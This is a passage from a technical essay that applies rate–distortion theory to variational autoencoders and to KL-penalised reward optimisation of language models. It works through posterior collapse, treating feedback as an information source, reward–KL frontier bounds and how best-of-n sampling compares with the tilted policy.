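The table also shows where real networks depart from the ideal line. Between rates of 0 and 6 nats the sum barely changes, as the theory predicts. By 156 nats it has doubled, so the frontier has bent well away from the line and changing the weight can select intermediate points. Even there, training doesn't always find the optimum. By the reported figures, the model trained at a weight of 0.15 scores 20.1 on the objective for a weight of 0.10, slightly better than the model trained at 0.10, which scores 20.4.

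Reporting rate and distortion separately helps only if the distortion has a fixed scale. With a normal decoder of fixed variance v, the loss is the squared error divided by 2v, plus the rate multiplied by a weight w, so the trained network depends only on the product wv. Kim and Lee (2024) point out in *Beta-Sigma VAE* that researchers can therefore attribute the same network to different pairs of weight and variance, and each pair gives a different likelihood. Reported log likelihoods for models whose images look similar range from minus a million to a million.

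### Why VAEs ignore their codes

Posterior collapse occurs when a VAE's code carries almost no information about the input. If several points on the rate–distortion frontier give the same objective value, collapse is possible but not inevitable. Collapse can also be the unique optimum, when encoding information would increase the rate term by more than it reduced distortion.

Return to normal data with variance σ². At rate R, the best code leaves a squared error of σ²e^(−2R), so the β-VAE objective is

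σ²e^(−2R)/(2v) + wR,

up to a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives an error of wv and a rate of ½ ln(σ²/(wv)). If wv is σ² or more, the best rate is zero. The same happens separately to each component of data made of several independent normal variables. Components with variance above a common threshold receive some rate, and the others receive none, a pattern that Cover and Thomas call reverse water-filling. The code vanishes altogether once the threshold passes the largest variance.

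Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a matching criterion for the ordinary ELBO, where w = 1. Collapse occurs when the decoder variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. They conclude that collapse is not merely an optimisation failure. Their experiments on several architectures agreed with the threshold.

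Optimisation still matters, so developers often raise the β-VAE weight gradually from near zero, which lets the network learn to use its code before the rate is heavily penalised. Other remedies match the average code distribution to the prior directly or give the encoder a more flexible family of distributions. *λ-VAE* (2026) argues that such methods apply one correction to the whole training objective without a unified explanation of why collapse happens, so research on the problem continues.

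### Setting a rate

Training at a chosen rate R* replaces the weighted sum with a constrained problem: minimise D subject to R ≤ R*. Unlike a fixed weight, the constraint can specify a point on a straight stretch of the frontier. Rezende and Viola's 2018 algorithm GECO enforces constraints of this kind by adjusting the weight during training, much as Ziegler's team did to keep a language model near a target KL.

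Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, use a version that keeps a running average of the rate and multiplies the weight at every step by

1 + α(R − R*)/R*,

where α here is a small step size. If the rate is 10% above target and α is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.1%. A rate below target lowers the weight instead. They trained image models at targets of 20, 60, 100 and 140 nats.

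Codes with the same rate still differed depending on how distortion was measured. When part of the distortion came from a neural network's measure of visual similarity instead of pixel error, the uncertainty spread more evenly across the numbers in each code. Pixel error concentrated precision in a few of them. The total number of nats limits how much information a code can hold, but the choice of distortion affects which information it holds and how that information is distributed across the code.

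Another way to deal with the difficulty of choosing a weight is to learn the whole rate–distortion curve. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small component that rescales each layer of the network according to the β-VAE weight. Each training step samples a new weight between 0.01 and 10, and after training the user can move along the curve by changing that one input. In one comparison, this took 5,040 seconds, compared with 38,492 for eight separate β-VAEs. Across the paper's tests, the resulting curves were competitive or better. But the method still selects models by weight, so it can't distinguish between points on a straight stretch of the curve, which all score equally at the same weight.

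Strano and colleagues note that most current image VAEs combine pixel error with perceptual losses and with adversarial losses, which reward images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Under these departures from the textbook objective, distortion is no longer a negative log probability, so D + R is no longer a negative ELBO and the bound H − D ≤ I no longer applies. The bound I ≤ R still holds, because its proof uses only the encoder and the prior.

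Many of these VAEs compress images for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) report in *Unified Latents (UL)* that developers of such systems have usually set the KL weight by hand. The team instead trains a diffusion model as the prior, alongside the encoder. A prior that can adapt to the codes matches them more closely, which makes the rate a tighter bound on the information in them. A fixed normal prior needed about three times the bitrate for similar reconstruction quality. To prevent collapse, the team multiplies the decoder's loss by 1.3 to 1.7 in most experiments, equivalent to a β-VAE weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

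The best rate in these experiments depended on the size of the generator that used the codes. Reconstructions improved steadily as the rate rose from 0.035 to 0.116 bits per pixel, but a small generator produced its best images at 0.035 bits per pixel and a medium-sized one at 0.059 (about two kilobytes for a 512 × 512 image). Codes with a higher rate were harder for the generators to model, and the small generator lost more quality than the medium-sized one as the rate rose.

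## Reading distance from the reference policy as a rate

The VAE objective and the penalty form of reward optimisation are both an expected score minus a KL divergence from a starting distribution. Korbak and colleagues made the resemblance exact by deriving the penalty form as an evidence lower bound, the quantity a VAE maximises. Their derivation maps most of one problem onto the other, but it does not establish what the information measured by the KL divergence is about.

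### Reward as evidence

Hold the prompt fixed, and suppose each response y either succeeds or fails, with

p(success | y) = exp(r(y)/λ).

A probability can't exceed one, so no reward may be positive. If a reward has a maximum, subtracting it from every score meets this condition without changing the tilted policy. In Korbak's example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With λ = 1, success means being inoffensive. With λ = 0.5, the probability of success is the square of the probability that the text is inoffensive, as if the text had to pass two independent checks.

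Now take any policy π and find the log probability that a draw from π₀ succeeds:

ln p(success) = ln Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

= ln Σ π(y) · [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / π(y)]

≥ Σ π(y) ln [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / π(y)]

= E[r]/λ − KL(π‖π₀).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The last line is the penalty form divided by λ. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of responses given success is π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / p(success), which is the tilted policy π_λ. As before, the shortfall is KL(π‖π_λ), which is zero when π is the tilted policy.

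In the earlier example with responses A to D, subtracting the top score gives rewards of −3, −2, −1 and 0. At λ = 1, D always succeeds and A succeeds 5% of the time. A draw from π₀ succeeds with probability 0.234, which has a logarithm of −1.452. The tilted policy has an expected reward of −0.916 and a KL of 0.536, so its bound is also −1.452. Keeping π₀ unchanged gives a KL of 0 and an expected reward of −2, so its bound is lower, at −2.

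Korbak and colleagues conclude that tuning can fail because the tilted policy is a bad target or, separately, because training doesn't reach it. They also argue that the method succeeds more because of the KL term than because of reward maximisation. Without that term the policy collapses, whereas generative distributional control gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution, even though it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

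The derivation supports the Bayesian interpretation less than it might seem to. It holds for any reward with a maximum, any π₀ and any positive λ, so it can't show that exponentiated reward is a sensible measure of evidence. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) make the related point in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that for any policy, one can construct an objective it optimises.

The derivation does fix the translation:

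| Variational autoencoder | Reward optimisation |
|---|---|
| Code | Response |
| Prior | Reference policy π₀ |
| Encoder | Tuned policy π |
| Exact distribution over codes, given the item | Tilted policy |
| Decoder's log probability of the item | Reward divided by λ |
| Distortion | Minus the expected reward |
| KL of the encoder from the prior | KL(π‖π₀) |
| β-VAE weight | KL price λ |
| Data item | The event "success" |

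The comparison in the last row is weak. A VAE trains on thousands of items and gives each its own distribution over codes, so a code can reveal which item produced it. Here there is only one item, and a source with one possible value transmits no information. For the KL to be an information rate, the tuned policy must depend on something that varies and that π₀ does not depend on.

### The prompt as the source

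The prompt is the obvious candidate for the source, because it varies. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) starts with a prior over responses that is the same for every prompt. As with a VAE's rate, the policy's average KL from such a prior is the mutual information between prompt and response plus a mismatch term, which is zero when the prior equals the policy's average response distribution over all prompts. If the prior is optimised along with the policy, the objective becomes expected reward minus λ times this mutual information. This is a true rate–distortion problem, with a penalty on how much the responses depend on the prompt.

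Developers penalise a quantity other than mutual information. The standard objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, conditions both the tuned policy and the reference policy on the prompt. The token-by-token estimate of the penalty also conditions both on the preceding tokens. Tutunov's team recovers ordinary DPO by setting its prior to π₀(y|x), which breaks the link to mutual information because the proof needs a prior that doesn't depend on the prompt.

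The KL divergence from π₀ can be smaller or larger than the mutual information between prompt and response. Suppose users ask for the capital of France or the capital of Japan, equally often, and π₀ always answers "Paris" or "Tokyo" correctly. The response identifies the prompt, so the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An untuned model has a KL of zero, so KL is not an upper bound on the mutual information. Now suppose instead that π₀ gives the same stock refusal to each question 1% of the time, and tuning makes the model always refuse. The KL is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but the mutual information is zero because both prompts get the same response.

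In other settings, the context is the source. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi, 2022) considers a company that can see who is visiting a website but must use a channel with limited capacity to tell a separate controller which advertisement to show each visitor. With 16 advertisements, four bits per visitor are always enough, and the paper studies how well the company can do with fewer. A language model needs no such channel because it both reads the prompt and writes the response.

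*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) studies agents that are penalised for their KL divergence from a default policy with access to less information. For instance, the default policy might not receive the agent's goal as input. The KL is then an upper bound on how much the agent's actions reveal about the information withheld from the default policy. In reward optimisation, both policies receive the prompt, but only the tuned policy has been trained on the feedback.

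### The feedback as the source

Let T be the feedback, meaning either the labelled comparisons or the reward function fitted to them. Treat T as random, since other labellers or other pairs of responses would have produced different feedback. Each possible T leads to its own tuned policy π_T. Write π̄ for the average of these policies, weighted by the probability of each T. For a given prompt and any response,

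ln[π_T(y)/π₀(y)] = ln[π_T(y)/π̄(y)] + ln[π̄(y)/π₀(y)].

Averaging both sides over T and over responses Y drawn from π_T gives

average of KL(π_T‖π₀) = I(T; Y) + KL(π̄‖π₀).

This is Hoffman and Johnson's decomposition of the VAE rate, with feedback in place of images. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, give the same identity for an agent that chooses actions after observing a state. They call the last term the "marginal-to-prior slack". This term is never negative, so the average KL is an upper bound on the information a response carries about the feedback. The prompt does not complicate the bound here, because the proof compares policies on the same prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the information conditional on the prompt, provided the feedback was collected independently of the prompt.

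In a simple example, there are two responses, A and B, and two equally likely reward functions. One scores A at 1 and B at 0, and the other does the reverse. If λ is 1/ln 9, or about 0.46, one point of reward multiplies a response's odds by nine. If π₀ also gives each response a probability of one half, the tuned policy chooses the favoured response 90% of the time. The average of the two tuned policies is then π₀, so all of the KL divergence from π₀ is information about the reward function.

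The other rows of the table change one thing at a time:

| π₀ (A, B) | Reward functions | Expected reward | Average KL | Information about T | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Opposed | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Opposed | 0.83 | 0.351 | 0.282 | 0.069 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Both favour A | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |

In the middle row, the reference policy π₀ chooses A with probability 0.8, and the tuned policies choose it with probability 0.97 or 0.31. The tuned policies average 0.64, and the gap between this and 0.8 accounts for the mismatch. In the bottom row, both reward functions lead to the same tuned policy, so the response carries no information about which one the developer used. The top and bottom rows have the same KL and the same expected reward, but the KL is all information in the top row and all mismatch in the bottom row.

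In real tuning, shifts in the average policy and information about the particular feedback presumably both contribute substantially to the KL. Almost any group of labellers would prefer a model that answers a question to one that continues it with more questions, so learning to answer shifts the average policy and carries little information about the particular feedback. Learning one group's taste for bullet points carries more.

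Measuring the split would require collecting feedback several times and training a policy on each set. An estimate of the information based on M policies cannot exceed ln M nats, so two policies would give at most 0.69 nats, even if each run's KL reached 20. The random seed also affects KL, as Ziegler's runs showed, so some of the KL may be information about the seed rather than the feedback.

The bound also applies to each response separately. Someone who reads m independent responses could learn about T up to m times the average KL, as long as the feedback contains that much information. A model with an average KL of 10 nats per response may therefore have learned far more than 10 nats from its labellers.

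*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) is a precedent for treating the objective as the unknown. In it, an agent has uncertain beliefs about its environment and can use only a limited amount of information from them when it acts. That amount is the rate, and the distortion is the expected shortfall in performance compared with the best decision. Shannon's theory gives the smallest possible shortfall at each rate. In reward optimisation, the source is the unknown objective T, and the distortion is the reward lost by not giving the best response under T.

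### A single reward function

A developer usually has one set of feedback and one reward function, so the average policy is the tuned policy itself, the mutual information is zero, and the entire KL counts as mismatch. A theorist can imagine other feedback that labellers might have given, but the choice of alternatives then determines how the run's fixed KL is split between information and mismatch.

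The relative entropy that remains has at least two concrete meanings, even without an ensemble of reward functions. One is extra code length, as with a VAE's rate. Storing the tuned model's responses in a code designed for π₀ takes, on average, KL(π‖π₀) more nats per response than storing them in a code designed for π.

The other meaning concerns search. Ortega and colleagues ask how to measure the effort of drawing at random until a draw lands in a target set. They require the effort to depend only on the probability p of landing there, to rise as p falls, and to add up across stages when a search narrows in stages. Only multiples of −ln p meet these conditions. Since a search takes 1/p draws on average, the effort is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

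They then use rejection sampling to connect this cost to the tilted policy. Draw a response from π₀, accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and repeat until one is accepted. The accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. The chance of accepting any one draw is the probability of success from the ELBO derivation, and rearranging that derivation gives

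ln(expected draws) = KL(π_λ‖π₀) + (r_max − E[r])/λ.

With responses A to D and λ = 1, the search takes 4.3 draws on average, and the logarithm of that is 1.452. The KL accounts for 0.536 of this, and the shortfall in reward accounts for the other 0.916. KL is therefore a lower limit on the logarithm of the average number of draws. An average shortfall of five points at λ = 0.1 would put that logarithm 50 nats above the KL. Ortega's team also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how such information quantities relate to computing time or memory, so KL can't be used to estimate how much computation a training run needs.

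### Learning the reference policy

These ideas belong to a theory of bounded rationality that predates the tuning of language models. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses mathematics from statistical physics to describe agents that trade expected utility against the cost of processing information. The objective in the 2015 paper is the penalty form, with utility in place of reward and 1/λ as an "inverse temperature".

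The 2015 paper traces the approach to economics, including Christopher Sims's work on people with limited attention, and to control theory. In Emanuel Todorov's version of control theory, the penalty for steering a system is the KL of its steered behaviour from its behaviour when left alone. Psychologists have also used the budget form. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* models people sorting ellipses by roundness, with a cap on the KL between their choices and the habits they had before seeing the ellipse.

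In much of this work, the agent faces many situations and can choose its prior as well as its policy. According to *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), the best prior is the policy averaged over situations. The agent can find it by tilting the prior by the utility in each situation, replacing the prior with the average of the tilted policies, and repeating, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for computing rate–distortion functions. When this converges, the prior matches the average policy, so the average KL equals the mutual information between situations and actions.

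In the two-response example with opposed reward functions, this procedure moves the reference probability of A from 0.80 to 0.64, then 0.55, then 0.52, approaching 0.50. VAE developers do something similar when they train the prior alongside the encoder. Developers tuning a language model normally keep π₀ fixed, so the mismatch remains.

*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) describes how agents shift from actions suited to the situation at hand to "abstract" actions, which do fairly well in many situations, as the penalty λ on information increases. Suppose the two opposed reward functions both give a third response, C, a score of 0.7. If the reference policy is free to adapt, the best policy always gives C when λ is above about 0.56. Below that value, it favours A or B, depending on the reward function.

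With only one reward function, a learned reference policy does not limit how far repeated tuning can move the policy. The average policy is the tuned policy, so setting the reference to that average resets the KL penalty to zero. Alternating between tuning the policy and updating the reference eventually puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response; keeping π₀ fixed prevents this.

The problem is relevant to a scheme Ortega outlined in Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2024). Rejection sampling is slow when λ is small because it rejects nearly every draw. The scheme therefore samples from a mildly tilted policy, fine-tunes the language model on the accepted samples, treats the result as the new reference, and repeats. It stops when every sample in a batch also passes the acceptance test for the λ the developer wanted.

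If fine-tuning were perfect, each round would add to the inverse temperature, 1/λ. For responses A to D, with 0.5 added per round, one, two and four rounds give the tilted policies for λ = 2, 1 and 0.5. The first round moves the model 0.14 nats from its latest reference and the second moves it 0.13, but together they move it 0.54 nats from the original reference.

The scheme is a practical way to reach a strongly tilted policy in easy steps. It lacks the averaging over a source that links Blahut–Arimoto to mutual information, so only the stopping rule prevents collapse. That rule depends on batch size, since the samples in a larger batch are less likely to all pass, so it doesn't enforce a KL budget. Ortega's note ends just as it turns to prompts, with the information term in its formula left blank.

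Tutunov and colleagues also propose learning the prior, and do so within a generalised DPO loss. They observe that optimising the prior and the policy together can only lower the loss. A lower loss is weak evidence of a better model, because a prior that gives preferred responses very low probability lowers the loss without any change to the policy. The paper reports no experiments.

### Units, decoders and ties

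Treating feedback as the source makes KL a bound on information, but reward optimisation still lacks three features of a VAE. The first is a common unit. With a proper decoder, distortion and rate are both in nats, so a β-VAE weight of one has a definite meaning. Reward has an arbitrary scale, so λ must convert between reward and nats. Sweeney and colleagues describe a theory called active inference that avoids this problem by defining utility as the logarithm of a probability, so that utility is also in nats.

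A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula has a natural scale. At λ = 1, the tilted policy's odds of one response over another are the odds under π₀ multiplied by the odds that a labeller prefers the first. This gives λ = 1 a simple interpretation, but it is no reason to think that one unit of labeller preference is worth exactly one nat of KL.

Reward optimisation also lacks a normalised decoder. In a VAE, low distortion proves that the code is informative, as in Alemi's lower bound on mutual information, but the proof requires a decoder whose probabilities sum to one over all possible items. Exponentiated rewards needn't sum to one over possible reward functions, so a high reward doesn't prove that the responses are informative. In the bottom row of the table above, the policy earned a reward of 0.90 even though its responses carried no information about T.

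An ideal VAE can trade rate for distortion along a straight line because its decoder adapts to make up for whatever the code leaves out. Informative and useless codes can therefore have the same ELBO. Reward optimisation has no decoder and its reward function is fixed, so this tie does not arise. As λ falls, the tilted policy's KL rises steadily unless every response has the same reward. Because λ is also the slope of the reward–KL frontier, the frontier is strictly concave until it reaches the maximum reward, and each positive λ corresponds to a single point on it.

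This depends on π₀ staying fixed. If the reference policy adapts in the example with the compromise response C, a tie returns at a penalty of about 0.56 per nat, where the best policy switches. At that penalty, always giving C earns a reward of 0.70 and carries no information about the reward function, while favouring A or B earns 0.86 and carries 0.29 nats. Both policies, and every mixture of them, score the same on the penalised objective.

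## How much reward a KL budget can buy

How quickly the reward–KL frontier rises with the budget K depends on how reward is distributed over π₀'s responses. To study this growth alone, we assume that the optimised reward is the true reward, so overoptimisation can't occur.

### A formula for the frontier

Take a single prompt, and let g be the gain, meaning the expected reward under π minus the expected reward under π₀. Let t = 1/λ, and define

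ψ(t) = ln E₀[exp(t(r − r̄))],

where E₀ is an average over responses from π₀ and r̄ is their average reward. This is the log moment generating function of the centred reward. It equals the earlier ln Z once the rewards are shifted to average zero. Near t = 0 it depends mainly on the variance of the rewards, and as t grows it depends more and more on the highest ones.

The identity that showed the tilted policy to be optimal now reads

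tg − KL(π‖π₀) = ψ(t) − KL(π‖π_λ).

The last divergence is never negative, so g is at most (KL(π‖π₀) + ψ(t))/t. This holds for any policy and any positive t. Each t therefore gives a ceiling on the gain from a budget of K, and the lowest ceiling is

g ≤ minimum over t > 0 of (K + ψ(t))/t.

The minimum is at the t where K = tψ′(t) − ψ(t), and the upper bound there is ψ′(t). The earlier calculation of the frontier's slope gave these same expressions for the tilted policy's KL and gain, so the formula is the reward–KL frontier.

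Researchers who study unreliable forecasts had the same formula long before it was applied to tuning language models. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) considers a planner whose probability model may be wrong, such as a model of how long the hundredth customer in a queue will wait. The planner wants to know how bad the expected outcome could be if the true distribution is within a given KL divergence of the model. Finding the worst distribution in that range is the same problem as finding the best policy within a KL budget.

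### Three reward distributions

**Gaussian rewards.** If rewards under π₀ are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then ψ(t) = σ²t²/2. The ceiling is K/t + σ²t/2, which is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals

g = σ√(2K).

The root law is exact here at every budget, so the frontier is a straight line in the root-KL distance d, with slope √2·σ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), which credits the result to Hu and Hong, shows that the optimal distribution is the original normal distribution shifted up by g, with its spread unchanged. Raising the average by one, two and three standard deviations takes 0.5, 2 and 4.5 nats, respectively.

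**Exponential rewards.** Now let rewards start at a minimum and have an exponential upper tail, with a standard deviation of one. The tilted policy's rewards are again exponential, with a larger mean, and

K = g − ln(1 + g).

At large budgets the logarithm hardly matters, and the gain grows almost in proportion to K. The marginal gain per nat is (1 + g)/g standard deviations, which never falls to one. If a developer sets λ at or below one standard deviation per nat, the penalty form therefore has no optimum, because a policy can always score higher by moving further from π₀.

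**Right or wrong.** Suppose a response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and π₀ is correct with probability p. Tilting raises the success rate to some q, at a cost of

K = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

When q reaches 1, the KL divergence is ln(1/p) nats, and increasing it further cannot raise the reward. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time needs 2.30 nats to solve it every time, and one that solves it 1% of the time needs 4.61. Any reward whose maximum π₀ sometimes reaches also stops rising after a finite KL.

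The table gives the largest possible gain in each case, in standard deviations of the reward under π₀:

| KL budget (nats) | Gaussian | Exponential | Right or wrong, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 5.94 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.61 | 3.00 |

The three gains are almost the same at a KL budget of 0.01 nats, but at 10 nats the gain for the exponential reward is more than four times the gain for the right-or-wrong reward.

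The Gaussian formula keeps its form when averaged over prompts. If every prompt has the same KL penalty coefficient λ, a prompt whose rewards have standard deviation σₓ gains σₓ²/λ in expected reward and uses σₓ²/(2λ²) nats. Averaging both and eliminating λ gives an average gain of s√(2K), where K is the average KL and s² is the average of the variances. If half the prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, then s is 2.24, and the second group receives nine times as much KL as the first. Giving every prompt the same KL would lower the coefficient to 2, the average of the standard deviations. Only the spread among responses to the same prompt counts in s, because a policy can't raise its reward by choosing prompts that tend to score higher.

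### Why small budgets give a square root

The agreement in the top row of the table is general. If ψ is finite in some interval around zero, it has the expansion

ψ(t) = σ²t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the upper tail is the longer one. The gain ψ′(t) then starts as σ²t and the KL starts as σ²t²/2. Eliminating t gives σ√(2K) for the first term, whatever the distribution. Lam proves this and works out the next term:

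g = σ√(2K) + κ₃K/(3σ²) + ….

The ratio of the second term to the first is √(2K)/6 times the skewness κ₃/σ³. Exponential rewards have a skewness of 2, so the second term is 15% of the first at 0.1 nats and 47% at one nat, by which point the expansion is of little use.

The first term is sometimes accurate at much larger KL budgets than expected. The rewards of responses A to D in the earlier example have a standard deviation of exactly one under π₀. At 0.14, 0.54 and 1.40 nats, the first term predicts gains of 0.53, 1.04 and 1.67, and the true gains are 0.55, 1.08 and 1.69. At 2.30 nats, where the policy always gives response D and the frontier ends, the predicted gain is 2.15 and the true gain is 2.00. The four rewards, 0, 1, 2 and 3, are far from normally distributed, so a roughly square-root curve over a few nats is weak evidence that rewards are Gaussian.

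In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues explain the square-root pattern with a version of the same argument. For a small change in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because the initial policy has not been optimised for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. Reward should therefore grow with the square root of KL.

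To make this exact, multiply each response's probability under π₀ by 1 + εu(y), where u has mean zero and variance one under π₀. The KL is then about ε²/2. The gain is ερσ, where ρ is the correlation between u and the reward. Together these give

g ≈ ρσ√(2K).

Any small change that raises reward therefore gives a gain proportional to the square root of the KL, even if the change is badly chosen. The choice of direction affects only the slope of reward against d. The tilted policy has ρ = 1, whereas a change with ρ = 0.5 needs four times the KL for the same gain. So a linear rise in reward with d doesn't show that a training run is on the frontier.

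A straight line doesn't imply that the changes are small, since Gaussian rewards give an exact straight line however large the change. Because the straight line seems to hold in practice, Bai's team suggests that most of training stays in the region of small changes. But at 10 nats, a typical response's probability has risen 22,000-fold, which isn't a small change.

A budget of tens of nats may still be a small change to each token. If the reward is a sum of m independent contributions, one per token, and the policy chooses each token independently, then both the gain and the KL are sums over tokens, and the expansion only requires K/m to be small. With 200 exponentially distributed contributions, a budget of 10 nats allows 0.05 nats per token, and the largest gain is 4.96 standard deviations of the total reward. The root law predicts 4.47, and the largest gain for a single exponential reward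 would be 12.61. The root law holds to within about 10% because the sum of many small contributions is close to normally distributed. This could explain the root law at tens of nats, but it has not been established, because a real reward model scores the whole response and one sentence can change the score sharply.

Bai's team also suggests, more speculatively, that in the region where reward is linear in √KL, training merely concentrates a model on things it already does rather than teaching it new skills. The exponential and right-or-wrong cases count against this. Every tilted policy only reweights responses that π₀ could already give, yet the frontiers in both cases leave the straight line within a nat or two.

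If assistants of different sizes have parallel lines, a developer could forecast a large model's reward by training a small one, measuring its slope, and adding the predicted gain to the large model's starting score. On the frontier with Gaussian rewards, the lines are parallel when the reward model's scores have the same variance across each model's responses. A developer can check this before any training by sampling responses from each model.

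### When the square root is a limit

Bai's guess that the line might be an upper limit on reward is correct under a condition that Mroueh identifies. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2 for every t, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Putting this inequality into the formula for the frontier gives

g ≤ σ√(2K)

for every policy, whether it comes from reinforcement learning, best-of-n or anything else. As Mroueh notes, a better algorithm can't break this limit. Only a different distribution of rewards under the reference policy can.

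The parameter σ in this theorem is at least the standard deviation, because ψ(t) is close to half the variance times t² near zero, but it can be larger. In the right-or-wrong case with p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3. Using that as σ would limit the gain from one nat to 0.42, but the tilted policy gains 0.59. The smallest valid σ is 0.43, which gives a limit of 0.60. Someone who estimates the standard deviation from samples and uses it as σ in the bound σ√(2K) can therefore wrongly conclude that a training run has beaten the theoretical maximum.

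The condition always holds for bounded rewards. If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, then g ≤ M√(2K), which Mroueh derives from Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how much two distributions with a given KL can differ. But most reward models end in a linear layer with unbounded output, so Mroueh doesn't consider this assumption realistic.

Rewards with somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, have a limit with an additional linear term:

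g ≤ σ√(2K) + cK,

where c describes how slowly the tail decays. Exponential rewards with a standard deviation of one satisfy this with σ = c = 1. The limit at 10 nats is 14.5, compared with the true maximum of 12.6. If the upper tail is heavier than exponential, ψ(t) is infinite for every positive t and there is no limit at all. A policy can then put a tiny probability on extremely high rewards and achieve any gain with an arbitrarily small budget, which becomes a serious matter when those high rewards are errors in the proxy.

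If the tuned policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian too, with parameter σ_π, the gain is also at most σ_π√(2KL(π₀‖π)), with the KL in the opposite order. This second limit can be tighter than the first when tuning has narrowed the range of rewards.

### How close best-of-n comes

Gaussian rewards make it easy to check best-of-n against the frontier, because tables of the normal distribution list the expected maximum of n draws. For n = 100, the expected maximum is 2.51σ above the mean. The KL formula for best-of-n gives 3.62 nats, and the frontier at that KL is 2.69σ.

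| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Frontier at the same KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.67σ | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 0.94 |

The ratio rises slowly, so the best-of-n reward isn't quite linear in d even when rewards are exactly Gaussian. A slight curve like the one Gao's team found in its proxy rewards is therefore not evidence against Gaussian rewards.

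A tilted policy could gain 2.51σ with a KL divergence of 3.14 nats, which is 0.47 nats less than best-of-100 uses for the same gain. Nearly all the difference comes from the spread of rewards. Tilting shifts the reward distribution without narrowing it, whereas the best of 100 draws has a standard deviation of only 0.43σ. Narrowing a normal distribution by that much adds 0.44 nats without raising the average.

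The ratio depends on the reward distribution. If rewards are exponential, best-of-100 gains 4.19 standard deviations and the frontier allows 5.48, so the ratio drops to 0.76. If responses are either right or wrong, best-of-n is exactly on the frontier, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response by one factor and that of every incorrect response by another, as tilting does. With p = 0.1, best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time at a true KL of 0.89 nats. The usual formula gives a KL of 1.40 nats, where the frontier reaches 81%, so using it makes best-of-10 look far from optimal.

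Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the frontier in a simplified setting, where the language model draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution and the reward is a sum over tokens. With a budget of δ nats per token, they set n = exp(mδ), which gives best-of-n and the tilted policy the same upper limit on their KL. As m grows, the two policies' rewards per token converge, and the KL per token between the policies goes to zero.

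The theorem gives theoretical support for the good performance of best-of-n in practice, but it concerns KL per token, so the total divergence between the policies needn't vanish. Also, n has to grow exponentially with response length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs about 22,000 samples, and a 400-token response needs about 490 million.

Yang's team also ran numerical checks outside the limit. With randomly chosen distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed within 0.5 nats. Best-of-100 on Gaussian rewards is 0.49 nats from the tilted policy with the same KL, so the 0.01-nat agreement depends on the rewards the team tested.

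Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M, but it is too loose to show that the policies are close. The bound contains the factor exp(2M/λ)·exp(−K/2). A tilted policy's KL can't exceed 2M/λ, so this factor is at least exp(K/2), and the bound grows with the budget K. With a budget of 4 nats, the bound is at least 36 nats.

### An exact identity

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the tilted policy's gain exactly, with no condition on the tails:

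g = λ[KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_λ)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which is the same in either order. The proof takes a few lines. The definition of the tilted policy gives

r = λ ln(π_λ/π₀) + λ ln Z.

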